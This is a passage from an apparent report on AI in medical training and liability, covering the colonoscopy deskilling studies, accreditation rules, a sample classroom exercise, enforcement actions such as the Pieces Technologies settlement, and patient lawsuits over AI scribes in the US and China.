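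Ngo expects automated grading to reduce human bias and relieve overworked teachers in Vietnam. Hou and colleagues object that software that compares answers with a standard solution overlooks the student's reasoning, and that a teacher who sees only the score can't tell what that reasoning was. Their objection is weak for multiple-choice questions but much stronger when students have to explain a diagnosis.

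Software that marks papers consistently can also be unfair. Suppose it fails 12 of the 50 students who write in a second language (24%) and 8 of the other 150 (5%). The gap may reflect what the students know or how they write. To find out, teachers could mark a sample of passed and failed papers without seeing the names or the software's scores.

Simulated patients let students practise emergencies such as cardiac arrest without endangering anyone, which is especially useful at rural schools, where students see few real cases. But students may absorb biases built into the software and apply them to real patients. If every simulated heart attack happens to a man with crushing chest pain, a student may be slow to suspect one in a woman who feels sick and breathless. Each case is realistic, so a teacher who reviews them one at a time won't notice the pattern. The school should count, across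 the whole set of cases, which kinds of patients get each disease and which are portrayed as difficult or dishonest.

A patient may not know that a trainee is relying on AI. Someone who agrees to see a student probably assumes that the student will reach her own conclusions and that a senior doctor will check them. If the student presents a chatbot's diagnosis as her own, she also misleads the senior doctor, who thinks the student worked it out from seeing the patient. The student should tell both the patient and the senior doctor that she is using AI. If the patient objects, the student can nearly always do without it, because she is usually using it to learn.

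### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

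The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

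Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the doctors spent looking.

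Another result in the study makes a change in patients or workload more plausible as an explanation. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. Lost skill could explain both declines only if the software failed to make up for it, yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points.

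Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. This may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression explains the overall decline less well, because detection fell at all four centres.

It is also uncertain whether patients came to harm. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

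Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found no study other than the Polish one with direct evidence of such a loss, and treated its result as an early signal.

The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if the loss was real, regular unaided work did not prevent it. A hospital should therefore not only give its doctors time to practise without the software, but also measure how well they perform without it and tell them the results.

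### Less experienced doctors and students

A more recent Norwegian trial included less experienced doctors and found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure is rougher than the one in the Polish study, because doctors estimate the size by eye and not every polyp is an adenoma.

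| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards appeared higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers took account of which doctor did each examination. The doctors who did most of the later examinations had found more polyps from the start. The results therefore don't clearly show that the doctors learned from the software or lost skill. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, which makes a small effect hard to detect. That phase also came almost two years into the study on average, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

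The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. This would reassure a hospital that gives up its software for good, but not one whose software fails while its doctors are still used to having it.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, so this study could also have missed a loss of skill.

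Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to students who have AI from their first case.

Studies of students have mostly measured attitudes and use. Ngo cites a survey in southern Vietnam in which 92.2% of healthcare students had no understanding of AI in health care and 70.6% had never been formally taught about it. Medical students in a Palestinian study used ChatGPT often and reported that it helped their academic work and saved them time. But students who save time on a case report may skip the work that would have taught them to diagnose, which a survey of their opinions won't reveal.

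The experiment with junior specialists in the previous section is more informative about judgment, but it measured the decisions they made with AI available and did not test what they could do without it months later.

### Zhang Wenhong's objection

Zhang Wenhong, an infectious disease specialist at Fudan University, became famous in China during the Covid-19 pandemic. At a forum in Hong Kong on 10 January 2026, he said that he refused to introduce AI into hospital medical record systems. *Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion* (Wei, 2026) reports that his main concern was training. He has used AI and says he can spot its errors, but he fears that young doctors who are given its output as the standard answer will never learn to do the same.

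One reply is that these doctors will work with AI whatever their teachers prefer, so they should learn to use it under supervision. The Association of American Medical Colleges takes this view. Its *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the goal as enabling the future workforce to use AI in practice and adapt to new technologies.

Not using AI can also harm patients. At a hospital in Ningbo, software that looks for signs of pancreatic cancer reviewed more than 180,000 CT scans and flagged over 20 cancers that had initially been missed. The figures come from the hospital, and Wei doesn't report how many false alarms the software raised.

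Zhang Wenhong also thinks future doctors must learn to assess whether an AI diagnosis is reliable, so the two sides disagree only about whether students can learn this while using AI from the start or must first learn to diagnose without it. The studies above don't settle this question. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to teach students to do each task without AI first. For example, a student might read a hundred chest X-rays on her own before seeing the program's marks.

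Zhang Wenhong's confidence in his own ability needs testing too. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate when the supposed AI was wrong. Keeping AI out of the record system also wouldn't stop a student from consulting a chatbot on her phone.

### Which rules bind a medical school

The firmest requirement in the United States takes effect on 1 July 2027, when the LCME will begin requiring medical schools to teach the appropriate use of AI in diagnosis and patient management. The LCME approved the change in February 2026 after a public hearing, and its draft standards for 2028–29 keep the same wording. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but schools can hardly do without it because state licensing boards generally expect US-trained MDs to come from an accredited school.

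The requirement doesn't specify hours or topics, or require schools to test whether students can recognise a wrong answer from an AI, so a school might try to meet it with a few lectures. Parts of the LCME standards that don't mention AI may protect students and patients more. Schools must supervise students whenever they are involved in patient care, and assessment must include direct observation. A student facing dismissal must see the evidence against her and have a chance to respond, and responding would be difficult if the evidence were a score that nobody at the school could explain.

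Until July 2027, US schools must rely on general rules, such as privacy law and their hospitals' own policies. Laws on disclosing AI use to patients also apply on the ward. In Texas, for example, a supervising doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis probably has to disclose it even if a student typed the question.

The AAMC's principles for using AI in medical education are voluntary, although the association co-sponsors the LCME, which accredits MD programs. AAMC's *Meeting the Moment* lists six: keep the focus on people, use AI ethically and transparently, give everyone equal access, train staff and students, develop courses with other disciplines, and monitor the results. AAMC's *Explore Critical Resources to Guide and Advance Your Use of AI* now lists seven. Without equal access, some students may pay for a better chatbot than others can afford, and marks for coursework may then partly reflect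 income.

The AAMC's separate list for admissions and the selection of trainee doctors calls for notice and explanation, human judgment and protection against bias. A school that grades with software would do well to apply this list to examinations too, since failing one can damage a career as much as a rejected application.

Schools can also use free teaching materials. *Applying the Principles for Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Medical Education* (Ragsdale, 2025) provides a workshop with a leader's guide and three case studies, and names the three AI tools that helped produce it. An international committee convened by MedBiquitous, a programme connected with the AAMC, sets out what educators should be able to do in twelve areas, including clinical training and assessment.

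In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a draft guide on AI in education on 11 June 2026, together with the health care draft discussed earlier. According to LexisNexis China, the education draft covers the security of AI applications in that sector, and comments on it also closed on 24 June. The education ministry's information centre helped draft the general part of the series, which gives the guides some standing with schools, but universities don't have to follow them.

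Under the health care draft, a physician has to confirm an AI's diagnosis, and a student on a ward could not do this in the physician's place.

Chinese universities' own rules apply more directly. Tsinghua University forbids graduate students to use AI for ghostwriting or fabrication, requires them to disclose AI use, and bans entering sensitive or unauthorised data into AI models. Supervisors are responsible for oversight, according to China Daily (2025). Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Guidance on Development and Governance of AI in Education and Teaching* (2025), a trial version, asks departments to write more detailed rules. This makes sense for a medical faculty, because a general university policy is unlikely to cover what a student may do with a patient's record.

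National policy in China encourages schools to use more AI. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies, promotes a wide range of uses, including more effective classroom surveillance of teachers and students. China's *教师生成式人工智能应用指引* ("Guidelines for teachers on using generative AI") are more cautious and stress independent thinking, academic honesty, algorithmic bias and data security.

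Chinese scholars have proposed broader reforms. Hou and colleagues want schools to protect the relationship between teacher and student, strengthen the teaching of compassion, and share oversight with government, society and hospitals. Xu, Qu and Xu (2026), in *Ethical dilemmas and solutions of artificial intelligence-empowered medical education*, recommend much the same. Both groups argue from principle, so their agreement isn't evidence that the reforms work.

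Their most useful proposal is regular training for teachers, including practice in checking AI output against other sources. Their warning that AI will produce skilled but unfeeling doctors is more speculative. Ngo describes an AI coach in Arizona that analyses students' interviews with patients and gives the students feedback on their communication, which might make them more empathetic.

| Framework | What it asks of a school | Does it bind the school? | Who checks |
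|---|---|---|---|
| LCME standards | Teach the appropriate use of AI in patient care | Yes, for US MD programmes, from July 2027 | The LCME and its survey teams |
| AAMC principles | Ethical use, equal access, training, monitoring | No | The school itself |
| TC260 education draft | Secure use of AI in education | No | The school itself |
| Tsinghua's rules | No ghostwriting; disclosure; no sensitive data | They bind its own graduate students | Supervisors |
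| Proposals by Hou and colleagues | Teacher training, compassion, shared oversight | No | Nobody yet |

### One teaching session

Students can practise much of this in 50 minutes. No trial has tested the session suggested below, and there is limited evidence that doctors do better when they record their own view first. However, recording it lets the teacher see how each student's thinking changed.

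The teacher uses an invented patient, so no real data enters any system. She prepares the AI's answers beforehand, so every student sees the same ones and she knows which are wrong. Students know that some answers contain errors, but not which ones. Over a term, most of the answers should be correct, or the class will learn to reject whatever the AI suggests.

**Recording a diagnosis (8 minutes).** A 67-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless ten days after a knee replacement. She has a slight fever, a fast pulse, a low oxygen level and a swollen left calf. Students work alone and write down the most likely diagnosis, one alternative, how confident they are, and what finding would change their minds. They hand in a copy so they can't revise their answers later. The operation and the swollen calf should make students suspect a blood clot in the lung, which can kill quickly.

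**Reviewing the AI's answer (5 minutes).** The AI suggests pneumonia, mentions the fever and low oxygen level, and cites a treatment guideline. The students check which facts the AI used. A careful student will notice that it leaves out the operation and the calf.

In this 10-minute step, each student keeps or changes their diagnosis and gives a reason based on the patient. "The AI cited a guideline" is not enough, because a guideline on treating pneumonia doesn't show that this woman has it. Students who keep their diagnosis must also explain why, since stubbornly holding to a first answer can be as dangerous as deferring to the AI.

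The teacher then compares the first and final answers. In a class of 24, the results might look like this:

| | Right after seeing the AI | Wrong after seeing the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong at first | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 |

The table shows that six of the 13 students who answered wrongly had recognised the clot but abandoned that diagnosis because of the AI's output. These six need practice in defending a diagnosis, while the other seven need to learn the signs of a clot. If the teacher had collected only the final answers, she would have seen 13 mistakes and might have given another lecture on blood clots.

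**Tell the patient (12 minutes).** Students work in pairs, with one playing the patient. They can adapt the wording suggested earlier for clinicians, but a student also has to explain her own role. She might begin:

> I'm a medical student, and Dr Shah is in charge of your care. I used a computer program to help me think about why you're short of breath. It suggested a chest infection. I'm more worried about a blood clot, because of your operation and your swollen leg. I've told Dr Shah about both, and she's coming to examine you now.

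The "patient" then asks two questions the student hasn't prepared for, such as "Did you put my name into it?" and "Would you have thought of the clot without it?" The student has to answer truthfully, even if it's embarrassing. On a real ward, she would fetch the doctor before starting this conversation, because a suspected clot can't wait.

In a 10-minute discussion, the teacher reveals what was wrong with the AI's answer and asks students who followed it what persuaded them. She shouldn't grade the session, because students who expect to lose marks for changing their minds will hide that they did.

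**Diagnosis without AI (5 minutes).** Each student diagnoses a short new case alone, without AI, and does the same with another case a month later. The teacher compares the results with those of a class that spent the same time on ordinary case discussions. If the students who practised with AI do worse, the school should give them more cases to diagnose without it before they use it again.

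## What happens when the rules are broken

If a hospital breaks a rule by never telling patients about its AI, a regulator can penalise it even if nobody was hurt. A patient can also sue, but if she sues over a bad outcome, she has to prove that not being told about the AI harmed her. As of December 2026, no court is known to have decided a claim that a doctor failed to disclose AI used in a diagnosis. Most legal actions so far have been about exaggerated accuracy figures or visits recorded without permission.

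### Who can act and what they can impose

| Enforcer | What triggers action | What it can impose | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | A missing AI notice, or misleading claims about a product | SB 1188: $5,000 per negligent violation, $25,000 per knowing one. HB 149: $10,000 to $200,000 per violation | Settled with Pieces Technologies in 2024 |
| Illinois licensing department | Breach of the therapy act | Up to $10,000 per violation | No well-known case |
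| US Food and Drug Administration | An unsafe or unauthorised device | Warning letters, recalls, injunctions, fines | Polices products, not what doctors tell patients |
| US health department's civil rights office | Misuse or poor protection of patient data | Corrective plans; almost $2.2 million a year for the worst violations | Concentrates on hospitals that haven't analysed their security risks |
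| European data protection authorities | A complaint or a data breach | Orders to stop using data; up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | The UK regulator criticised the Royal Free in 2017 but did not fine it |
| Authorities under the EU AI Act | A chatbot that doesn't identify itself as AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The duty dates only from August 2026 |
| Medical licensing boards | Unsafe or unprofessional care | Conditions on practice, suspension, loss of licence | No well-known case over undisclosed AI |
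| Accreditors | Failure to meet their standards | Loss of accreditation or certification | AI certification is new and voluntary |
| Courts | A lawsuit | Compensation and orders to change a practice | Several cases over ambient scribes are pending |
| Employers | Breach of hospital policy | Retraining, loss of access to the software, dismissal | Rarely public |

DelMonico (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, calls the penalties under Texas's SB 1188 harsh. Their severity depends on what a court counts as one violation. A radiology department that carelessly failed to tell 400 patients about its software might owe $5,000 if the court counts one violation, or $2 million if it counts one per patient. The statute also allows penalties of $250,000 per violation when someone knowingly uses patients' health information for financial gain.

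Under House Bill 149, the attorney general must give a clinic 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the clinic could have corrected but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be corrected. A clinic that continues a violation can owe up to $40,000 a day. Patients can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under this statute.

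DelMonico notes that licensing boards can discipline a doctor whenever technology contributes to unsafe or improper treatment. A doctor who lets software write her conclusions therefore risks her licence even where no statute mentions AI. A board is less likely to discipline a doctor for failing to tell a patient that AI was used if the care was otherwise good, except in places like Alberta, where the regulator has told doctors to disclose it.

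Accreditors have less direct power over AI because the Joint Commission's guidance and certification are voluntary. Chambers expects such frameworks to gain practical force anyway as federal agencies withdraw. For example, patients' lawyers could cite them in court.

According to Chambers, US enforcement is moving from federal agencies to state officials and private lawsuits. The Justice Department's AI task force is responsible for challenging state AI laws, so a hospital has more reason to worry about enforcement by its state attorney general or lawsuits from its patients than about federal enforcement.

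### The Pieces Technologies settlement

The best-known enforcement action over AI in care relied on consumer protection law rather than an AI statute. State attorneys general can use this law against companies that mislead customers, and Texas's Ken Paxton did so in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major hospitals in the state were sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

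Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement made up by the software, such as a diagnosis the patient never had. Paxton called the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

For five years, Pieces must explain to customers what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor to check them. It admitted no wrongdoing and still considers its error rate accurate. According to Healthcare Dive, the company says the settlement was not financial, so patients received nothing from it.

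A hospital buying software can learn from the case, because the advertised error rate is extremely hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors affect fewer than one summary in 100,000, testers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A buyer should ask how many summaries the company checked, who checked them and what counted as severe.

### Lawsuits over recorded visits

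Most of the lawsuits by patients have been over ambient scribes. In July 2025, Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego. He later learned from his medical notes that a scribe made by Abridge had recorded it. In late November, he filed a proposed class action in the San Diego Superior Court, seeking damages and a correction to his records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

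Saucedo alleges that nobody asked his permission and that the recording went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. KPBS (2025) reports a more serious allegation, that the software inserted statements into medical charts saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". If this is true, the problem goes beyond missing consent, because nobody could trust the hospital's other consent entries either. Sharp has declined to comment on the pending case, and no ruling has been reported.

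Saucedo can win without showing that a diagnosis was missed. California's penal code allows damages of $5,000 per violation, as ArcaMax notes, and a patient can claim them without proving financial loss. A class action covering 20,000 recorded visits could therefore seek $100 million. This gives lawyers much more reason to sue over AI scribes than over software that reads scans.

More cases followed in 2026. In April, Christina Washington and two other patients sued the California health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) objects to recording confidential conversations and sending them to outside systems for automated processing. TechTarget identifies the recording tool as Abridge's. In November, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a similar lawsuit under Pennsylvania's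 wiretapping law.

At the end of that month, Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faced a class action that went further. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the hospital allegedly let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. A parent who agreed to a scribe taking notes may not have agreed to those uses, so a hospital can face such a claim even if it asked permission to record.

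None of these allegations has been proved. The nearest ruling came from outside health care in August 2026, when a federal judge in California partly dismissed a lawsuit against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings. The judge allowed claims about real-time interception, eavesdropping by a third party and the collection of voice data to proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Several plaintiffs lost their privacy claims because they hadn't shown that they could reasonably expect the meeting to be private, which should be much easier for a patient talking to her doctor to show.

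Chambers reports that a federal court let breach of contract claims against a large US health insurer proceed because the insurer's policies had promised that clinical staff would decide on coverage, while an algorithm allegedly took part in those decisions. The court later ordered the insurer to hand over extensive information about the algorithm. A hospital that promises patients "a doctor reviews every result" should therefore make sure this is true, since a patient's lawyer may ask for the evidence.

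### What a patient must prove in a consent claim

A patient who sues over undisclosed AI in her diagnosis has a harder task than Saucedo. She must prove four things:

1. The doctor did not tell her about the AI.
2. The AI's part in her care was material.
3. She would have chosen differently if she had known.
4. That choice would have avoided the harm.

The patient must show that each element of her claim is more likely than not to be true. For the third, most US courts that follow *Canterbury* ask what a prudent person in her position would have done if properly informed, while English courts ask what she herself would have done.

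Suppose a woman in Texas has a chest X-ray. An AI program flags nothing abnormal, and the radiologist looks at the image and agrees. Nobody tells her about the program, and that omission breaches SB 1188. Fourteen months later, doctors find lung cancer, and the tumour turns out to be faintly visible on the first X-ray. The hospital then asks ten other radiologists to read that X-ray without the program, mixed in with other scans so that they don't know which one matters, and four of them see the tumour.

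| What she must prove | The evidence | Does she succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told her | No notice in her letters or her record | Yes |
| The AI was material | Surveys show that most patients want to know; no court has ruled | Uncertain |
| She would have chosen differently | She says she would have asked for a reading without AI; few patients do | Doubtful |
| Her choice would have avoided the harm | Four in ten radiologists see the tumour unaided | No |

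Her claim fails at the last step because a reading without the program would have had about a 40% chance of finding the tumour, and she needs more than 50%. The hospital broke the law by not giving notice, but this probably made no difference to her health. The attorney general could still penalise the hospital.

The third step is also difficult. The hospital's lawyer could point to the Aberdeen breast-screening service, where very few women opted out of AI. Those women kept both human readers, but their choice would still help the hospital argue that a prudent patient would have accepted the program. By the time of the trial, the patient's own account of what she would have done is also influenced by knowing that she had cancer.

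If eight of the ten radiologists had seen the tumour, the fourth step would favour her. But she might then have a simpler claim, that her own radiologist was careless to miss it. That claim doesn't depend on whether anyone told her about AI. So a consent claim is likely to fail when the tumour was hard to see, and to add little when it was easy to see.

Her best chance is to show that the program made the radiologist less accurate. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, when breast-screening readers could see the AI's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. If similar evidence existed for chest X-rays, an expert could argue that an unaided radiologist would probably have found the tumour. She would still have to persuade the court that she would have asked for an unaided reading.

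A patient who sues over a missed tumour must also show that finding it earlier would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

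### When the hospital has lost the evidence

In the example, everyone knows what the program showed. If the hospital had deleted the output, the patient would have trouble proving even that. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them.

Berz considers a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to England's health service, has recommended the tool, relying on it is normally reasonable. Relying on it may be negligent if the doctor used it outside its intended purpose, if nobody had tested it on patients like this one, or if other findings contradicted it. To prove any of these, the patient needs to know which tool the doctor used,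 what it showed and how the doctor weighed it against the other evidence.

English judges have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had never measured the noise its workers faced, although the law required it to. The Court of Appeal therefore judged the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

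Berz would ask the same questions about AI, namely whether the defendant had a duty to keep the program's output and whether that duty was meant to preserve the kind of information now missing. If the answer to both is yes, a judge could more readily accept the patient's version of events. The patient would still have the burden of proof, but the defendant could not benefit from a gap in the evidence that it had created.

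The argument is persuasive, but it extends older cases to a new situation, and a court could limit it. It also helps with only part of a consent claim, because missing records may support a conclusion about what the program displayed or whether the doctor mentioned it, but can't show what the patient would have chosen.

Berz notes that the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In the example, the cancer came to light after 14 months, by which time a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant one. A hospital would be safer keeping the program's output for as long as it keeps the scan.

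In 2026, a judge in Washington state decided that patients have no right to the audio recorded by an ambient scribe. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* calls this one of the first such rulings in the country and reports that the judge compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. A patient who disputes what her doctor told her may therefore be unable to get the best evidence of it just by asking.

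### Doctor, hospital and maker in China

Under Chinese law, the hospital is usually the defendant. Article 1218 of the Civil Code requires it to compensate a patient who is harmed through its own fault or that of its staff. It can then recover money from a doctor who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The maker of a medical product must pay for harm caused by a defect in the product, even if the maker was not careless. The patient can also claim compensation for that harm from the hospital.

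Wang and Zhou, in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, apply these rules to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that more than 830 hospitals had installed on their own systems by June 2025. They conclude that hospitals and doctors are more likely than the model's developer to be liable for a misdiagnosis, because DeepSeek offers information and advice, a doctor makes the diagnosis, and the company warns users that the model's answers are for reference only.

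Product liability depends partly on whether the software counts as a medical device. According to Wang and Zhou, this depends on whether it processes data from medical equipment, such as scans, for a medical purpose, and whether doctors mainly rely on it. A hospital could therefore change the legal position by how it uses the software. For example, connecting DeepSeek to its scanners and letting doctors approve the results without reading them would make the software look more like a device and the doctors more careless.

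Even if the software counts as a device, the patient has to prove that it was defective, and every diagnostic program makes some mistakes. Wang and Zhou propose asking whether it performed as well as a "rational algorithm" should. They admit that this standard is vague, and in practice they would judge whether the developer took proper care with the data, testing, warnings and later monitoring. A claim against the developer would then depend largely on proving carelessness, which product liability is meant to spare patients from having to do.

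A hospital that adapts DeepSeek takes on more responsibility. If it retrains the model on its own records and the new version misses a patient's stroke, the patient will struggle to show that the original developer caused the error. The hospital should keep the original version and its test results so that investigators can tell whether the adaptation caused the fault.

Wang and Zhou illustrate the doctor's duty with a detailed but false story that spread online in March 2025, about a Beijing court hearing China's first case over an AI misdiagnosis, with a family claiming three million yuan. They treat it as a hypothetical case in which 80% of the hospital's initial diagnoses relied on AI reports and doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing each one. On those facts, they think the doctors may have failed in their duty of care. Some images are quick to read, so a short review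 doesn't prove carelessness. Comparing the time doctors spent before and after the software arrived would be more revealing.

A search of China's public database of judgments found no real case over medical AI software. However, *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition of artificial intelligence-assisted* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes 17 disputes about AI in the diagnosis of children, all linked to one hospital and drawn partly from mediation and the hospital's legal files. The difference may arise because disputes settled in mediation don't produce published judgments.

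Yang and Yang attribute seven of the 17 disputes mainly to faults in the algorithm and seven to negligence by the hospital. In 11, they judge that the parties held responsible did not match those who had caused the harm. The figures come from one hospital, so they can't be generalised, and some of the reporting is unreliable. For instance, the article states that 55.2% of cases took longer than a reasonable time to resolve, which is impossible with 17 cases. The article is still evidence that such disputes occur in China, even though they don't appear in the courts' public records.

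A claim over failure to inform is separate from a claim over misdiagnosis. Zhang cites research in which 13.72% of Chinese medical disputes involved a breach of the duty to inform, the second most common cause. In the closest decided case to undisclosed AI, a hospital used a surgical robot to guide electrodes into a patient's skull without mentioning the robot on the consent form. According to Wang and Zhou, the court held that the hospital had violated the patient's right to know and taken away the chance to choose a less invasive method. The robot added a physical risk, so the ruling doesn't establish that a doctor must disclose software that only reads a scan.

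Doctors who use public chatbots also risk breaching patients' privacy. Legal Daily cites a warning that hospitals and staff who carelessly upload patients' health information to an outside model may face administrative penalties and civil claims. A patient could therefore have a privacy claim even if the chatbot's advice was correct.

Some hospitals have tried to divide responsibility in advance. A Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* makes developers liable for insufficient training data, proven design flaws and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for installation, training and audit logs. Clinicians are liable if they skip the required checks or override a correct recommendation and harm results. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, a review with independent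 experts divides the responsibility.

Most of this is sensible, but the rule on overrides is unfair. A doctor can reject advice for good reasons and still be wrong. Wang and Zhou would protect her if respected colleagues would support her choice, and Berz also thinks departing from AI advice isn't negligent in itself. Under the Shenzhen rule, following the AI is the safer choice for an unsure doctor, which encourages the automation bias that her review should prevent. The hospital includes this scheme in its consent process, but a patient who has read it shouldn't have to work out which party to sue.

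### How people assign blame

Juries decide many US malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge a doctor who disagrees with AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors a fictional case in which a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage.

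In two versions of a case put to jurors, a radiologist found no bleed on a scan and the patient came to the same harm. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the warning. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

The result gives radiologists a legal reason, as well as medical ones, to read a scan before seeing the AI's output. But the two versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the first was unaided, so it's unclear which difference influenced the jurors. More than half still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. Reading every scan twice also takes time that a busy department may not have.

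The same team had earlier found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI than if she had disagreed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing and leads to needless tests. Jurors were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital that measures its AI's error rate may protect its doctors as well as its patients.

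Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in 2026. People held a hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor.

The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together: the AI did the main task with limited supervision, the AI produced a result that the doctor then reviewed, or the AI contributed to an assessment that the doctor was making independently. People blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the doctor made her own assessment. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice only if their doctors really work this way. A hospital that describes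 a two-minute approval as collaboration gives patients a false account of their care, and its logs could later provide evidence of this.

People don't always blame the hospital first. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that allowed more than one answer, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect diagnosis made with AI, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Dental patients often deal with a single dentist instead of a large hospital, which may explain part of the difference. Like the experiments, the survey measured opinions about responsibility, which a judge applying the law may not share.
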